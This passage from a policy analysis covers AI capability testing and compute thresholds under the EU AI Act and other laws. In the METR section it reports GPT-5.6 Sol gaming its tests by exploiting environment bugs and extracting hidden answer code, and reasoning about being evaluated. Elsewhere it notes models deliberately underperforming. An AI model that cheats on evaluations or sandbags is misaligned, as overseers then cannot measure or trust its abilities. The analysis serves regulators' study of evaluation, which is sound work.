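Even when a test works properly, a model's score depends on how much effort the testers put in. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, most of the best results on the MMLU-Pro benchmark come from elaborate set-ups, for example with 32 worked examples in the prompt and eight attempts at an answer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, expected its results for OpenAI's o1 to be underestimates because it had little time to improve the software through which the model acted and gave the model limited computing time.

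Safeguards can also hide an ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who counts refusals as failures will record an ability as missing when users might still be able to access it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. They found that companies rarely did both. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on any data they liked. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the tested models still refused requests.

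A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it do so. Even a careful tester working with an honest developer will miss capabilities that millions of users later discover. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act notes that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market.

### A model of missed crossings

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model that treats test results as a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. They place all dangerous abilities on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Testers cannot observe the system's true level directly, and their estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. In the model, tests for anything above the true level always fail, so there are no false positives.

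How well the tests work can vary along the scale. Bova and colleagues describe this with a detection rate for each level, which is high where the testers have many good tests and low where they have few. In any thin slice of the scale, the chance of a detection is the rate multiplied by the width of the slice. The testers miss the crossing only if they detect nothing in any slice between the threshold and the true level. Multiplying all those chances of a miss together gives an exponential:

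chance of detecting the crossing = 1 − e^(−A)

where A is the detection rate added up from the threshold to the true level. If the rate is constant, A is simply the rate times the distance above the threshold.

The second result is the bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level. With a constant rate, it soon settles at about one divided by the rate, so the estimate is half a unit too low at a rate of 2 and two units too low at a rate of 0.5. (Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but their formula makes it negative, since the estimate can only fall short.)

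Suppose the threshold is 5 and a system's true level is 7. The testers cover the scale at a rate of 0.5 up to level 6, but have run short of money for harder tests, so the rate above 6 is only 0.1. Then A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, and the chance of detecting the crossing is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If they had kept the rate at 0.5 throughout, A would have been 1 and the chance 63%. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels and sets of tests. The rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the chances of a miss that Bova and colleagues give.

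| Detection rate of the tests | True level 6 | True level 7 | True level 8 | True level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 86% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 throughout | 39% | 63% | 78% | 92% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 86% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 39% | 45% | 50% | 59% |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 10% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Good tests just above the threshold matter most for early warning. Testers who have them can catch 91% of systems at level 10 even without many harder tests, compared with 59% for testers who have only weak ones. Concentrating on the hardest tests eventually gives a high detection rate, but would very probably miss a system at level 6. If the threshold lies where tests are scarce, detection is poor regardless of the tests at lower levels. With a threshold of 8 and a rate of 0.1 from there on, testers would catch a system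 at level 10 only about 18% of the time.

Under this model, a capability test's sensitivity also depends on how far a system is above the line. Even at a rate of 2, the chance of catching a system at level 5.2 is only 33%. As with compute, systems close to the line are the hardest to classify, though here the only errors are failures to catch systems above it.

Bova and colleagues advise dividing a testing budget between tests near the current estimate of what models can do and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only near the current estimate increasingly underestimates models, because each new estimate rests on earlier ones that were already too low. If testers look only at a distant threshold, they may not notice models approaching it. Competition makes both problems worse by shortening the time available to build new tests.

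The formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats detections at different levels as independent. A fault like the one that ruined R1's scores would affect every test, so adding more tests of the same kind would not help. Bova and colleagues also say that detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations and that their figures are only illustrative. Their model is useful for deciding where on the scale to add tests, but it cannot provide the error rate of any existing test.

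### Three readings of one model

Recent evidence shows that testers can also be inconsistent about what counts as a success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

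The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
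|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, the usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the line and the other two methods would put it above. None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show, although breaking out of a test environment is itself a skill that would worry someone concerned about cyberattacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

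METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The trend argument is plausible for most new models, but it is weakest for a model that breaks the trend, the kind a regulator would most want to catch. METR also notes that OpenAI reviewed and approved its post before publication, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

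A wide range of estimates matters less when the whole range is far from the line. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The upper figure is nearly five times the lower one, but METR could still call the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

Test results are harder to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently than in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR did not report how often this happened or estimate how much it changed the scores. A regulator would need both figures to correct for the effect.

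### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can assume that the model lacks the capability until someone demonstrates it, or that the model has the capability until someone rules it out. The second policy, called precautionary classification, produces more false positives but fewer false negatives.

How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the ability as absent has an expected cost of p × M, and treating it as present has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

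p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, a developer should take precautions whenever the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 5%. Most of the models it restricts at probabilities near 5% may turn out to be harmless, even though the policy is working as intended.

OpenAI applied this approach to cyberattack capabilities in 2026. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had described the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but short of "High", the level below Critical. For the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule this out.

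An outside test supports the view that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating was borderline. *Model Evaluation*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that the model performed strongly on narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder benchmark. Irregular describes the rating as a "conservative deployment posture". But the CyScenarioBench result also gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it doesn't show that the rating was a false positive.

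The precaution had a modest effect on users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests. The precaution therefore relied on two rough judgements, one about the model and one about each request, and an error in either could disrupt a customer's legitimate security work.

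In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September after additional evaluations, stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold. By OpenAI's later judgement, the precaution had identified a true positive, and waiting for firm evidence would have delayed the stronger classification by several weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

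False alarms are more disruptive at this level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review the flagged action, while the task would stop for software that accesses the model directly.

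Under precautionary classification, every new leading model may eventually receive the higher rating, because developers will find it harder to rule out an ability as models improve and tests become too easy. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, "like other recent models". Giving every new model the higher rating may still be prudent, but a regulator can't then use the rating to decide which models deserve a closer look. The policy also depends on a developer applying it against its own commercial interest. Bova and colleagues list the opposite habit, dismissing early warnings as false positives to meet a deadline, among the barriers to effective testing.

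### Fixed abilities and a moving frontier

OpenAI's Critical level is an absolute line, since it describes what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. The AI Act's standard for "high-impact capabilities" is relative, set by what the most advanced models have achieved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also uses a relative definition, counting a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The paper contrasts this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a general-purpose model must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

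With a relative line, the regulator does not have to decide how much ability is dangerous. In principle, elicitation can also be less thorough. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not require the best possible tools in their tests because they only want to compare models, and a handicap that affects all models equally leaves the ranking unchanged. But handicaps are often unequal. The token limit that ruined R1's score did little harm to models that reasoned more briefly.

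The result also depends on which model is chosen to represent "the most advanced". In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, 9 of the 33 models reach the cut-off if the reference is GPT-4o, but only 2 do if it is OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the enforcement authority and recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The researchers would replace one when the top three models score within a percentage point of the maximum, and in 2025 they already thought HumanEval might have stopped distinguishing between leading models.

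The largest training runs are growing four- to fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that methods become six times more efficient each year. At those rates, a developer could match last year's best model with 1/24 to 1/30 of the compute used in this year's largest run. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a one-year capability window would cover models trained with less compute than a moving compute line set at a tenth of the largest run would.

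Brundage and colleagues point out that the window would cover very few systems if scores stopped rising quickly, and more if progress sped up. They accept that regulators often prefer imperfect proxies such as compute or revenue, which are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

The main objection to a relative line is that a model can fall behind the frontier, and so out of scope, while its abilities are still dangerous. An absolute line would keep the model in scope if the tests could detect those abilities. A relative line can also miss a specialised model that has poor general scores but a dangerous skill in one field, a gap that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their own definition. They suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, and covering any system that crosses at least one. This should reduce misses, but every added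 test is another chance of a false positive, so they also suggest letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

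## How does universal declaration work under current law?

Most AI laws require each developer to work out whether its own models are above a threshold and then tell a regulator or the public, rather than having an authority test every model. Universal screening in AI law is therefore mostly self-assessment, and it finds only the developers who realise that the rule applies to them, calculate correctly and report honestly. Small losses at each step add up. In an invented example, if 95% of developers above a threshold realised that the rule applied, 95% of those calculated correctly and 90% of those reported honestly, the rule would reach about 81% of its targets.

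### The European procedure

The EU's rules contain two compute thresholds, and a developer has to check its own model against both. The lower one comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines that term only in words, such as "significant generality", which a developer cannot calculate. The Commission's criterion also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text, so a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would not meet it.

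The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", since so many companies have to assess themselves. It chose 10^23 FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different figure in a public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of the smaller models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which did not represent what the Act should cover. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

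Under the Act, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, called providers, must keep technical documentation that covers training compute and energy use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they hand it over when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. A model between the two compute thresholds can therefore reach the market without any official having seen how its developer calculated its training compute. Some providers of open-source models below the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP don't have to keep this documentation, so a developer just under that threshold may have no documentation ready to show how close its model came.

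The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so presents systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. The notification must include information demonstrating that the condition has been or will be met. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has declared, it can designate the model as presenting systemic risk.

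The duty to notify legally depends on capability, and compute only creates a presumption of it. Under the wording shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model matched the most advanced ones would have to notify even if it had used only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Judging whether a model has reached that level is much harder than estimating its compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, so in practice developers can more easily check themselves against the compute threshold.

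The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting for an answer risks breaching them. The rebuttal is a second test for flagged models, which can remove false positives but cannot identify models that nobody declared.

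A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts many small adaptations, but it may also exempt some important ones. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, equal to a quarter of the compute it had used up to that point. If another company had done the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the one-third threshold.

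### When a developer can know its total

The two-week period starts when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, and the Act does not define that moment. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about its eventual total:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute it could use |
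| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design, with compute estimates based on trial runs |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside for it |
| 5. Start of training | First day | The first measurements of actual use |
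| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | The final total |

They prefer the fourth point, the moment of commitment, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. Plans can still change before then, so a regulator would receive notices about models that are never trained. Notice after that point would come late for a rule meant to prevent harm, because the developer has already begun to spend the money.

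Erben and colleagues are inconsistent about when this moment comes. Their table puts it days to two weeks before training, but their summary says one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. The difference matters because the developer then has up to two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that commits its chips three days before training and takes the full two weeks would notify eleven days into the run, while one that commits them four weeks ahead would have to notify at least two weeks before the run begins. The requirement to notify "without delay" may shorten the wait, but the Commission can't rely on it to learn of a run before training starts.

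At this stage a developer can report the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration of the run, its timetable, and how it estimated the compute. The Commission can check the arithmetic, but it has no model to evaluate. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has no model to test either, so it can do little more than compare its design with existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend two further submissions, one when training ends and one when the model is final.

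The scheme also assumes that training is a single planned event. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, without committing the resources at any one moment. Erben and colleagues would then require notice when a developer commits to a programme of training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Someone would still have to choose that period, and if it is too short, a developer could pass 10^25 FLOP through a series of updates without any one of them looking like a decision to cross the threshold.

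### Lines in other countries

Laws elsewhere differ in what they screen as well as in where they put the line.

| Law | In force | What it screens | Line | Who declares, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Model | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | The provider notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces its risks and reports serious incidents |
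| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Model and developer | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer publishes a report when it releases a model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Model and developer | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers register with the state, publish a safety framework and report incidents |
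| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | AI system | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree, with further conditions | The operator assesses and reduces risks, and submits the results to the science ministry |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Service offered to the public | Capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people | The provider carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm with the authorities |

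A developer with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would fall below the compute thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. In China, the developer's obligations would depend on whether it offered the model to the public, regardless of compute.

California does not require a developer to notify the state separately when a model exceeds the compute threshold. The report the developer publishes at release is in effect the declaration. If a developer wrongly concludes that it is below 10^26 operations, it publishes nothing, and officials have no figure to check. SB 53 also applies before release, to developers that have begun a training run and intend to use that much compute. New York's registration requirement gives the state a list of large developers, which is easier to compile than a list of models because revenue is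 easier to verify than compute.

The American thresholds also lack the European right of rebuttal. A provider in the EU can challenge the presumption created by reaching 10^25 FLOP. California makes 10^26 operations part of its definition of a frontier model, so a developer whose model is above the threshold but harmless has no procedure for seeking an exemption. Such a procedure is less necessary while California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, but the need will grow as more models pass 10^26.

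China's filing system comes closest to an official check of every member of a population, because providers file their services with the regulator, which can examine them. However, it selects services by their public influence, so it excludes a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous, but includes a chatbot with modest abilities and a large audience.

Some American legislators have considered going beyond self-assessment. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, bills discussed in Illinois and New York in 2025 combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. An auditor could catch a false statement in a developer's report, but only if the developer had already recognised that the law applied to it.

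### Checking a declared figure

The simplest check on a declaration is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would require both from every provider and call the comparison a test of "concordance", or agreement.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 8,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the developer assumes that the chips ran at 40% of that speed. The hardware method gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The model has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the parameter method gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

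The two estimates in this invented case could differ without anyone having lied. If the chips ran at 22% of peak speed, both methods would give 9 × 10^24 and the model would be below the threshold. Real training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed, so both 22% and 40% are plausible. Records of the chips' actual speed would resolve the discrepancy, but the two estimates alone cannot.

Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The Commission's 30% margin allows nearly as much, since an estimate 30% too high is almost 1.9 times one that is 30% too low (1.3 ÷ 0.7). Any declaration between about 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore hard to settle from estimates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 9.4 × 10^24, is near the middle of that range.

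At the other extreme, Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This cut-off should produce few false positives, because honest estimates rarely come close to it, but it would also miss substantial underreporting. A developer that reported its chips truthfully but only a quarter of its training tokens would create a gap of about a factor of four, or eight if honest error widened it. The regulator can ask for a more detailed justification in such cases, and it should probably do so for gaps well below a factor of ten.

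Even a strict cut-off would not catch a provider that underreports consistently. If it reports a third of its tokens and a third of its chip-hours, the two estimates will still agree. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing the estimates cannot detect this kind of fraud, because the provider supplies every input. They suggest adding a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which the Act already requires providers to document. Each additional figure makes a false account harder to keep consistent, though this one also comes from the provider.

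The cloud company that rented out the chips could provide independent figures. Its billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the customer's training compute. These records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer splits its work among several suppliers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission could not easily compel their operators to answer. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer these records as proof of compliance.

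Experts also disagree about which of the two methods is better. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design, because hardware estimates usually require assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also describes counting operations as more precise, and suggests using the hardware method for a first look at which models need closer attention. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple and does not require developers to reveal their architecture or data. Their argument is persuasive for models far from the threshold, but for models near it the regulator needs both estimates and the records behind them.

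For those records, Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of chips in use and their utilisation, together with the total running time, instead of a separate log for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half an hour, and separate logs would overwhelm whoever had to read them.

The choice of what to count can change a model's compute total much more than errors in counting. If a developer trained ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and combined them into one mixture-of-experts model, their total compute would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which would leave the combined model below the threshold. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they see no evidence that anyone has.

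Synthetic data (training material generated by another model) raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to produce reusable material, whereas Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation. A concordance check can't resolve such differences, because the two estimates will still agree if a developer leaves the same work out of both.

### The first months of enforcement

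The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the system does not yet fully cover them.

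The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (published accounts give the date as the 24th or the 29th). The requests show how much the system relies on self-assessment. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their additional duties.

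Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set, on safety and security, went to companies the Commission has not named, reportedly including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

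The Commission could identify those 30 companies because they were required to publish the missing documents. Anyone can notice that a company has not published a training summary, but a company that fails to report that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP looks the same to the Commission as one whose models are below the threshold. A duty to publish is therefore easier to enforce than a duty to notify, at least when officials already know that the model exists.

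The Act requires the Commission to ensure that an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the list nor a count of the notifications received appears to have been public by October 2026. With a count, outsiders could roughly estimate how well declaration works by comparing it with independent tallies, such as the about 30 models that were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. They would have to exclude models not offered in the EU and older ones still in the transition period.

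### Whether to move the European line

Recital 111 calls 10^25 FLOP an "initial" threshold, which should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. There is no sign that it had changed the threshold by October 2026.

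Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU compute threshold to 10^26, which would reduce the Commission's caseload and match the figure in California, New York and South Korea. Developers would still have to follow each law's own rules on what to count.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring only brief relief, because at four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months. Legislators agreed the current threshold in late 2023. To keep the same distance from the largest runs two and a half years later, it would have had to rise to between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore be lower, relative to the largest runs, than the current one was when it was agreed.

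For this reason, Erben and colleagues also want reviews twice a year. Each review would cover how many models the threshold captures, how capable recent models are and how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Frequent changes make planning harder, because a developer may commit to a training run of several months under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, and avoid changes that would affect runs already under way, except in an emergency.

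The strongest reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that notifications are useful even when the model turns out to be unremarkable. If the threshold rose to 10^26, developers would no longer have to notify the Commission of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and better training methods are making such models more capable every year. The Commission could still designate these models, but it would have to find them first. Notification is a small burden for developers compared with evaluations, incident reporting and security measures, but the Act ties all of these duties to the same threshold. The Commission therefore cannot raise the threshold to spare developers the heavier duties without also losing the notifications.

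## How can an authority find those who have not declared themselves?

A developer that fails to declare a model may have miscounted its compute, may not know about the rule, or may be hiding the model. An authority cannot tell which from the outside. It needs some sign that a model or company is above the threshold before it can question anyone, so the search is a form of targeted screening. The authority has to work out how much compute the developer used if the model is public, but if it is not, the authority has to discover that someone trained it, usually from evidence about chips, money or electricity.

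### The signs and what else produces them

Most of the signs in this table come from a survey of verification methods by Erben and colleagues.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rank | Released models about as good as models known to be above the line | Unreleased or untested models, and weak models that took a lot of compute | Efficient training, distillation, long reasoning, practice on the test questions |
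| Size of cluster | Who could carry out a large run | Runs spread over several sites, and sites nobody has reported | Serving users, recommendation systems, scientific computing |
| Cloud spending | Customers who rent enough chips for a large run | Developers with their own chips, and orders split between suppliers | Serving users, and experiments that never lead to a large model |
| Chip purchases | New owners of large capacity, before they train anything | Chips that someone resold or smuggled | Buying chips to rent them out |
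| Power use | Large sites, even if the owner keeps quiet | Small sites | Ordinary data centres and other industries |
| Insiders' reports | True totals, internal models and false declarations | Companies where nobody speaks up | Misunderstood counting rules, and grudges |

Only an insider is likely to know how much compute a company actually used to train a model. The other signs give the authority reason to ask a company for its records, which is the second stage of the screening. A sign can therefore be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate, as long as it is cheap to check and doesn't flag more companies than the authority can question.

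### Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 FLOP

The best public trial of this kind of screening is Epoch AI's search, current to mid-2025, for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI could not demand records, so its results indicate what an authority could learn before asking anyone.

The researchers looked at recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They checked every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware for a large run, which were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other developers in their database.

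To find developers they might have missed, they searched leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). On Chinese leaderboards they used a lower threshold and examined every model that outscored models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama-3 70B.

They then estimated each candidate's training compute. If a developer had published the model's size and amount of training data, or its chips and training time, they could calculate the total directly. Otherwise they used whatever evidence they could find. For Mistral Large, they combined the known cost of training with a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they relied on comments from Anthropic suggesting the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For several others, they inferred compute from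 benchmark scores.

The search produced a list of 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI rated 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Inflection-2 was the only model whose compute total came directly from the developer's announcement. The speculative entries include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the estimates are least certain for some of the most capable models of the time.

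Some of the 33 may be false positives. The start-up Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The researchers still entered it at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. They also included GPT-4.1, without a numerical estimate, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Better training methods could explain the improvement equally well in both cases.

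Image and video models lack standard benchmarks, so the researchers compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 in tests, and both developers had the hardware for a larger run, so the researchers put both models on the list. They classed two other strong video models, Kling and Seedance, among the 22 uncertain ones because they did not think the developers had enough chips. This is a sensible way to estimate a model's compute, but it works worst for a developer whose hardware nobody knows about. The researchers also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above the threshold and found none.

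Nobody can calculate the error rates of this search while the true totals remain secret. If all 55 models were above the line, the list of 33 included 60% of them. If the researchers were right that the other 22 were below it, the list included every model among the 55 that was above the line. Neither figure covers models the researchers never examined, including any that companies keep for internal use, which have no leaderboard scores or downloads. Still, a regulator could easily send 55 requests for training records, and honest answers would settle most of the cases.

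### From a benchmark score back to compute

Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train models whose developers had not disclosed it from the models' benchmark scores. It collected benchmark results for models with known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. For each model with undisclosed compute, it read off the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median. Because newer models perform better with the same compute, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family.

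An S-shaped curve flattens near the maximum score, which makes the estimates fragile for the best models. Take an invented curve on which

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × (log₁₀ C − 24)))

where C is training compute. An increase in score from 50% to 52% multiplies the inferred compute by 1.1, but an increase from 96% to 98% multiplies it by 2.3.

The researchers checked the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating that compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The last column of this table compares each result with the 10^25 threshold, so the accuracy check also serves as a small test of screening.

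| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Result at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | True negative |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | True negative |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | False positive |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | True positive |
| Llama-3 family held out together: smallest run | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | True negative |
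| Same: middle run | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | False positive |
| Same: largest run | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | True positive |

The method flags both rows above the threshold and two of the five below it, so half of its flags are wrong. Seven rows are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the two true positives are the same model, held out once alone and once with related models. But the false positives are where one would expect them, at 63% and 79% of the threshold.

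Five of the seven estimates are too high. This could be chance, but the curve would also overestimate the compute of models more efficient than those used to draw it. Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. An authority that kept using an old curve would probably flag more harmless models every year, and it could update the curve only if enough developers continued to publish their compute.

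A fivefold error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold if its estimate is between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6 × 10^25) all fall in that range, so benchmark scores alone could not show whether any of these models is above the threshold.

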